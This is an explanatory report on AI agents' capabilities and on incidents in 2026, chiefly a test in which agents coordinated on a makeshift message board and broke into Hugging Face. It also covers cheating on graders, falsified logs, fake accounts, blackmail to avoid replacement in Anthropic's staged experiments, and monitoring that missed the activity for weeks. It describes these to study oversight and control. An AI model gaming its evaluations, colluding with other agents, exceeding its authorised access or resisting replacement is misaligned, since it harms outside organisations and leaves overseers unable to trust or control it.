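Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows how much agents can do when both conditions hold. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and used AI agents to rewrite it in another programming language, Rust. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun is large, but the goal of a port is unusually well specified, because the new version should do whatever the old one did. An agent can run both versions to check whether a change broke something, and undo the change if it did.

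Freelance work has been much harder for agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That is a poor guide to what newer models can do. Even at the time, agents did much better on METR's tests, where GPT-5, released two months earlier, completed half of the tasks that take a person about three and a half hours.

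Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which is the part of the work that coding tests measure, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers is a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer.

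Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their staff give to AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Mythos Preview achieved the same success rate on METR's tasks at a length of about four hours. Naam calculates that projections based on METR's measure are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google.

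Much of this gap may come from whose speed is used to measure a task's length. METR's contractors are new to each task, whereas a company's engineer knows the code and may do the same work up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. That makes the comparison fairer to the models, but ambiguous requests and broken tools are also part of most jobs. But staff choose which tasks to give to an agent, and if they keep the easy ones for themselves, the company data would understate what it can do. Neither measure therefore gives the length of an average office task that an agent can do alone, but the company data are closer to ordinary work.

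### Why a clear specification helps so much

When software has to pass a set of tests, an agent can use them to catch its own mistakes. It can try something, see a test fail, and try again hundreds of times without asking anyone. In the 12-task example, good tests move the agent from the left side of the table towards the right. A research paper has no such test. An experiment can run without errors and still answer an uninteresting question, and the agent may not find out until a person reads the paper.

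Training has a similar effect. Developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale when a computer can mark the answers. Newsroom America says this works well for coding and mathematics, but less well for choosing a new research direction, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm. Models therefore get the most practice at the work they can also check most easily.

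A specification also replaces knowledge that an employee would otherwise have to pick up on the job. An experienced shop manager knows which supplier is usually late and which customers will complain. METR's tasks are self-contained so that neither the agent nor the contractor needs such knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An agent with a long time horizon may therefore be very capable but still lack the knowledge that an experienced employee has of a particular workplace.

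These features make METR's tasks easier to score and less like a job. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score them automatically, they don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Andon Labs' shops had all the features these tasks lack, with customers who lied, a budget that ran out, and orders that nobody could take back. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the Bun port was real work and went well for reasons one would expect from METR's results. His objection is more convincing against using the horizon to predict when AI will be able to run a shop or a ministry.

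A clear goal doesn't make every task easy, either. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR adapted for Opus 5.5, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, so the goal is very clear. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. For each model, METR then estimated the budget at which people would have made the same progress. An agent is the cheaper choice below that budget, and a person is cheaper above it. The estimates ran from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 per cent faster. METR thinks such improvements would cost roughly $2,500 per percentage point if people made them.

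The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal. An agent can learn that an idea has failed by timing the training run, but it still has to think of a better one. Porting a program requires far fewer new ideas, which is probably another reason the Bun project went so well.

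The models are getting better at judgement too. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but they rated those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish, since people have to do the marking and may disagree.

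For a business, the practical difference is how much supervision an agent needs. If mistakes are quick and easy to spot, one engineer can oversee days of work that once needed a team. Managers and officials spend much more time than engineers on decisions that no test can settle, such as whether to trust an applicant or which complaint to take seriously. Agents are weaker at this work, and their operators are less likely to notice when they do it badly.

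The same weakness would hamper an agent with an agenda of its own. Making itself hard to replace would be an open-ended project lasting several years. The project would involve other people, some mistakes would end it, and the agent could not test in advance whether its overseers would become suspicious. Sol's cheating was much easier, because it took place within a single task and the agent could see at once whether a trick had worked. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so obvious, since more serious problems would probably come to light as well. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

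## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the question of whose goal it served

In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated alone and on one task at a time. In July 2026, copies of it joined a much larger group of agents in a project that lasted days and involved many tasks. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

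OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact what they published. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

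### How the agents found each other

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. From 7 July, it started tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

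On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also organised themselves. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent began assigning work to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents developed rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing a plan, and often followed them. One waited for the agent in charge of a shared file to respond, announced a countdown, and took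 over only when nobody objected. But another gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

Early on 11 July, an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to exploit it. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early the next day. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

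### Cheating a check that wasn't there

The agents could have passed without breaking into anything. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, they had developed a cheat within four hours that let them work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the program marking the test would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the days the agents spent trying to fool such a check did not improve their scores.

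This mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
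| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain computers or login details for shared use | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Do work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the smaller differences may mean little. But the first row fits what the agents wrote to each other, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the grader worked rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

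One of OpenAI's figures supports this reading better than any quotation from an agent. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One of these tasks was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task. If the agents had wanted allies or access for their own sake, those with solvable tasks would have had just as much reason to join. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that solves its task submits its answer and stops, which leaves it less time to find the board. Still, it is the closest the evidence comes to a test in which the agents' task is changed, which could show whether they were pursuing an assigned goal or an agenda of their own.

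But OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents knew they were disobeying. They had given up on the task itself and were pursuing the pass mark that came with it, which is close to what Redwood calls fitness-seeking. OpenAI thinks training contributed to this. In a training run that fed into the research model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded them for it.

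Cotra told the interviewer Patel that the tasks being impossible probably mattered more than their subject. OpenAI had found an agent breaking out of its restrictions while working on a biology task that it couldn't complete because a tool was missing or broken. The investigators couldn't test this explanation by rerunning the experiment with other tasks, because OpenAI had closed off access to the research model. If Cotra is right, ordinary office work could trigger similar behaviour, since employers also assign tasks that can't be done as specified. Employees can usually explain the problem to their manager, but these agents rarely gave up.

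### When the agents worked for each other

Part of what the agents did is harder to explain as a means to an assigned goal. Some experiments could teach the group about the grader but would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Coordinators recruited volunteers, mostly agents that were running out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their own attempt. One agent with a very large budget left objected that it would be giving up its chance, but after others urged it on, it decided that its chance was close to zero anyway and agreed. Another agent had invented one of the experiments but called off its own run of it after judging that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. Cotra described this to Patel as limited altruism, with agents willing to accept a loss for a large benefit to the rest but not for a small one.

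Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks. They collected information and access because these might be useful to what they called the collective or the swarm. One noted that it had started with an assigned challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted an agent to ruin its own test so that others could cheat on theirs. In the Pilates case, the agent's unwanted acts at least served the person who had given it the job. OpenAI's agents kept helping each other this way for days, across many different tasks, so their behavior partly meets the definition of an agenda of their own. But their aim was narrow, because the collective mostly worked to get its members passing grades and collected access mostly for that purpose.

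Training may also explain the cooperation. OpenAI trains agents to work together in some settings and believes the habit carried over to settings where it had forbidden them to contact each other. The agents may also have taken each other's messages for instructions. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. This looks more like confusion about who is entitled to give orders than loyalty to a shared cause. Such confusion could be just as dangerous in a large organisation, because hundreds of agents could adopt one agent's mistaken aim without any operator having chosen it.

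Cotra finds these motives much more worrying than those behind earlier cheating. A year before, an agent might have spent a few minutes altering the tests its program had to pass. The most ambitious attempts METR had reported before the incident lasted hours. These agents worked for days on projects that could have taken weeks, and often sought computers, knowledge and freedom of action before they had a clear use for them. She argues that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using strangers' Hugging Face accounts during research runs in May, though not breaking into Hugging Face's servers, so the step was smaller than she implies. The agents must have combined habits that training had rewarded with a general ability to plan.

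Patel asked why the models cared about their scores at all, since a model is no longer learning from rewards when developers evaluate it. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless, and its developers would discard it. The same reasoning suggests that a model can keep an aim it acquired in training when it is given a real job, even if nothing in that job depends on the aim.

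### Knowing it was wrong

The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that OpenAI had intended it to hack Hugging Face. Many wrote that OpenAI had not intended this, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but almost all continued. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

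A few agents did stop. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first raised the idea with the others. Another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the plan. OpenAI also found agents that saw the board, judged the activity there unethical and declined to join. But the investigators searched all the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some noted that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they saw no way to do it.

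The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small experiments in doing so. Their reasoning shows that their aim was to deceive the automatic grader, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an aim to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but falsified records could still mislead an auditor who had to rely on them.

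### A genie, or a plot that continues itself

Most of this fits Thickstun and Schneier's view that the goal in such incidents is still the operator's. Schneier told Anadolu that the agents "are not trying to be malicious" and are acting on the understanding they have. His genie comparison fits the cheating well but the volunteers less well, because nobody had asked for the other agents to pass.

Archer (2026) goes further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra for the magazine Noema, and argues that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. That idea requires a system intelligent enough to overpower everyone but unable to notice when carrying out a command has become absurd. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would ask what the command was for. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story begun by earlier text but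 can't question it or take responsibility for it. On this view, the break-in shows the limits of AI's generality.

Some of the transcripts do read this way. One agent that came across a swarm took on the role of a member and began to write about sacrifice and "permadeath". Others came across the same board but questioned what the swarm was doing and left. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were extending a different plot. But if every possible action counts as extending a plot, the description can't help predict what an agent will do.

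The contradiction also holds only if disobedience is a failure to understand. The agents understood what OpenAI wanted and wrote it down before doing something else. A person who cheats in an exam also understands what the exam is for. An agent could keep a job that its employer wanted back without taking responsibility, in the philosophical sense, for its plans.

On the evidence up to 13 July, the agents broke in mostly to get the grade for an assigned task, though they were also beginning to form a group aim that no person had set. The following week's events might change that assessment. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own internal networks and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. They may still have been looking for the grader, but if they wanted to keep running or to keep their access for later use, that would be stronger evidence of an agenda of their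 own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine the period that would be most informative about such an agenda.

### Other signs of an agenda

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. It ran a cyber-security evaluation 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, according to Anadolu, Mythos used fake accounts that imitated real people and then tried to hide what it had done. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the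 institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no harm.

The fake accounts were deceptive, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents were trying to complete the challenge the institute had set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior" too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes similar cases from a second tester. These incidents make it much harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one faulty model or one careless company. They also come from tests in which testers switch off safeguards and ask agents to hack something to see how well they do it, so the 8 per cent figure would be a poor estimate for an agent that handles invoices.

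None of these agents faced replacement. Anthropic had tested that situation in June 2025 in *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of staged experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, an agent handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, so they couldn't have been acting only to protect that goal.

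This is more direct evidence of a motive to keep a position than anything from the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic had written the story so that the agent had few other ways to avoid being replaced, and each run was too short to show whether the motive would last. Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent).

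Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this scenario. Better training may have removed the tendency, or newer models may recognise the test because it is famous. Even if the training worked, it didn't make Anthropic's models safe in other situations. Mythos 5, a later model, took most of the unauthorised actions in the British tests.

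Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, produced the material most like Westworld but the weakest evidence. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, the program that booked Bird's Pilates class. Agents posted manifestos against humanity and founded a religion. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way of checking whether an account belonged to an AI.

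Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), used the timing of posts to estimate human involvement. An OpenClaw agent left alone checks in at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it disrupts that pattern. Li examined six episodes that had attracted wide attention. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, one was mixed, and two came from accounts with too few posts to judge. So none clearly started with an agent acting on its own. Timing can't prove who wrote a particular post. Even if an agent wrote a manifesto unprompted, that would be poor evidence of an agenda unless the agent then acted on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did far more than the Moltbook accounts, yet investigators reported no manifestos against humanity from them.

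### How hard the agents were to stop

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for about ten weeks it didn't realise the extent of what they were doing. On 12 May, during training, agents started leaving each other notes, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to end the test. In early July, the agents overloaded the system they were using, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI began to contain the incident only on 20 July, after another alarm.

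The agents' persistence came from the model itself. Erasing the messages destroyed their plans and shared notes, but new agents had the same habits and soon built a replacement. OpenAI had to withdraw the model to stop the behaviour, and placed it in quarantine. According to a reporter's notes in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the model had been permanently deactivated.

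This was easy for OpenAI because the research model had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had also joined the attack, but it remained in public use. OpenAI has a reasonable defence of this, since it found that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But Sol had already become difficult to do without in the investigation. Wijk and colleagues relied on it to read the transcripts, even though it had taken part in the attack, because people could not have read so much in the time available. Cotra told Patel that if Sol had held back the most worrying material, the investigators would have found it very hard to tell. They had no evidence that it did, and a rival company's model might have done the job instead.

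The companies also accepted some costly delays. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments three times, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool-using work with its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

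The Hugging Face attack may be the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano feared people would never see. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and tightened its procedures. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

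These decisions are good evidence that AI companies can still stop a model that misbehaves in the laboratory, even when stopping it is expensive. They are much weaker evidence about entrenchment, because nobody outside OpenAI depended on either the research model or GPT-6.1 Astra. If thousands of firms had been using GPT-6.1 Astra to run their payrolls, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving an unreliable model in place and leaving those firms unable to pay their staff.

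## Who has been replaced so far, and by whose decision

OpenAI could withdraw its research model because no customer relied on it. But staff at the AI companies now rely on agents for much of their own work. If AI is taking over people's roles, the change should appear at these companies first, because they have the newest models and employees who are keen to use them. The companies also have a reason to exaggerate the change, because they sell agents, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell its shares to the public.

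### Writing code and choosing experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's lines and ordinary programs generated some of the remaining code. By September the share was above 90 per cent, according to Rai's article on the company's stock-market filing, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

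Engineers have mostly stopped typing code, but they still set the goals and review the results. One employee said they had not written any code themselves in about five months. Claude has started to take over reviewing too. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. People struggle to keep up with the volume. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on a study that Anthropic published in October, notes that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

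The amount of code is a poor guide to how much of the researchers' work Claude has taken over. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

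A METR study, summarised in November in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

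Claude can already do some research from start to finish if people define the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and scored the research by how much of that gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

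Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than a researcher. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, and showed various models only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had done badly, and in 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion, but the test doesn't support letting it direct the work alone.

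### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, AI collaborates, and may do large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without human involvement, from spotting the problem to putting the solution into use. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, but Anthropic had not reached level 5 in any area it measured.

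Claude can "lead" a task without being in charge. At level 4, it makes many of the small decisions, while a person decides whether the task is worth doing. Similarly, a homeowner who asks a builder to put up a garden wall, and checks on the work now and then, leaves nearly all of it to the builder but has still decided that there should be a wall.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal documents. If they tend to give Claude too much credit, the 26 per cent is too high. That bias alone wouldn't explain the rise since February, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact share. A change in the raters or the records could also have contributed to the rise, and the records may well have changed, since employees who use Claude more are likely to write about it more.

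Human supervision is also more limited than the definition suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. The employee who assigned a task may also have been watching it.

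Agents still often depend on people to continue. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Employees had taken on the new job of managing agents and didn't have enough time for it.

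### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. That would be a much larger change, because choosing the questions is the most influential part of the role.

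AI agents still need a lot of help with long tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failures, so agents succeeded without help in fewer than half of all attempts at such tasks. At a hypothetical success rate of 70 per cent, they would have completed fewer than 35 per cent unaided.

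OpenAI also calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and doesn't mean that each researcher's agents could replace three colleagues. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still decided which results to pursue and which models to release.

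Agents have more clearly replaced people as a source of everyday technical help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Researchers asked people less because they found it easier to ask an agent. An Anthropic employee described the same change as a loss, because colleagues used to owe each other for small favours, whereas asking Claude "creates zero debt".

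### Fewer beginners

According to Rai, Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. But iXBT reports that beginners fell from 27 per cent of new technical hires in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of all technical staff. The number of beginners may still have risen. If the technical staff had doubled over that period, for example, it would have included a third more beginners than before.

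Anthropic says it now looks more for independence and judgement when it hires. Its study drew on staff records, surveys and 17 interviews, but it can't establish that AI caused the change, because the company was growing and reorganising at the same time. A young company growing this fast might prefer experienced people even without AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for a similar pattern across the American labour market in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each age group, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Because firms sometimes shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, they also compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm.

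Their first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. An update in August 2026 put the gap at 19 per cent, though it found no widespread displacement across the labour market. Because the gap is relative, employment in the exposed occupations may have fallen by less than 19 per cent. For example, if young people's employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would leave the exposed ones at about 89. Firms could produce such a gap without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who left.

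In the 2025 version, employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, so a general slump there probably doesn't explain the decline. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Both results fit the idea that AI now does the routine work firms used to give beginners, but they don't show it directly, because payroll records don't include managers' reasons for not hiring someone.

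A competing explanation is remote work. People can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them, so a firm whose experienced staff work at home may find beginners less useful, with or without AI. The Stanford economists found that the decline remained when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. That makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to remote work, but it could still explain part of the gap in exposed jobs that people can easily do from home.

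Wu's finding of no spike in graduate unemployment is another reason for caution. The two results are compatible, since a graduate who wanted to become a programmer but took a warehouse job isn't unemployed, and exposed occupations employ only some graduates. But if AI had already closed off most office careers to young people, unemployment would probably have risen as they looked for other work. The evidence so far points to a narrower loss, mostly among beginners in certain occupations.

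Most American firms haven't reported using AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share reporting AI use rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate it would take almost five more years to reach half, although adoption may well speed up. The survey counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a firm that has automated its billing. Firms that build AI into their own software often automate more. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* found that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, but these came from firms that had already decided to use it.

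### Handing over private decisions

People can also give AI a role in their own lives, as an adviser, a friend or a partner. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were handing over their judgement. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, did not read the users' messages. They had one Claude model screen out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one step of a human rating.

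The study counts someone as disempowered in a particular situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Asking for advice doesn't count, and losing a skill counts only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, for example, isn't disempowered in this sense. At the moderate level, a user treats the AI as a judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking it to "tell me if I'm a good person". At the severe level, they systematically hand over moral judgement to the AI, or let it make many decisions in different parts of their life.

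The table gives some of the rates. The last column is calculated from them.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 1 in 300 | about 5,000 |
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | about 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | about 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | about 270 |

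Severe cases are rare, but the paper estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use. Because each transcript covers only one conversation, the study would miss someone who followed bad advice and never came back to complain.

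Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote the messages for them, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some of these users later regretted this and felt that the messages hadn't really come from them. Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The AI had a kind of authority over this second group, but the users themselves had insisted on giving it that authority.

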